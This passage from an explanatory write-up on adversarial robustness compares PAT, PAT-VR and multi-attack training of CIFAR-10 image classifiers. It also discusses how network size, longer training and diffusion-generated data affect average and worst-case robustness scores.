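| PAT | 71.58 | at most 63.54, 6th | 3.04, 2nd |

PAT-VR ranks first for worst-case robustness, but its lead over PAT is too small to matter much in practice. It is 0.26 points on a scale where 100 means matching the specially trained networks.

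The average score favours networks with high clean accuracy, because it includes each type of attack at 20 strengths, many of them weak. PAT-VR's low clean accuracy therefore lowers its score, even if it resists the stronger attacks better. A defender who mainly expects weak attacks might reasonably prefer the networks at the top of the table.

The networks with the best average scores also combined several methods. Madaan and colleagues chose an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack at random for each training image, and penalised differences between the network's predictions for clean, attacked and noisy versions of the image. Their method therefore combines a wider range of training attacks with a penalty somewhat like TRADES or ALR. The ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

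Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best average score over the 20 strengths was 38.48 under the elastic attack, from a network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and 50.35 under StAdv, from ordinary PAT. VR's largest gains over ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training were under StAdv, but adding VR to PAT did not give the best protection against that attack.

The leaderboard dates from 2023, so it doesn't show which method leads now. It covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on larger images would take a lot of compute. The experiments comparing VR with MAX training, and those testing the Lagrangian attack and AWP, also used only image classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence about language models.

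### Larger networks and more data

To study network size, Dai and colleagues trained four residual networks with PAT, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101. The two smaller networks generally had higher accuracy, both on clean images and across the attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks may overfit to the attacks used in training. But the larger networks' lower clean accuracy could also mean that they trained less successfully in general. In the VR experiments, the wide network without a penalty likewise had lower union accuracy than ResNet-18, even though its clean accuracy was higher.

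Longer training with PAT raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The elastic attack caused the decline, while the worst-case scores for the other attack types improved. More training can therefore widen robustness in general while making a network more vulnerable to one kind of attack.

Generated data raised the average score more. Dai and colleagues added one million images from a diffusion model, an image generator, to the training set of a ResNet-18 trained with PAT. Clean accuracy rose significantly, and the average score reached 69.14, higher than any network on the leaderboard. The lead over the top network may not be real, because Dai and colleagues used weaker ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests in this experiment than for the leaderboard.

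The extra images barely changed the worst-case score. They seem to improve performance on many attacks without fixing the networks' largest weaknesses. In contrast, VR's clearest benefit on CIFAR-10 was to reduce one such weakness, that of ℓ∞- and ℓ2-trained networks to StAdv. The two methods might therefore work well together, but these experiments did not combine them.
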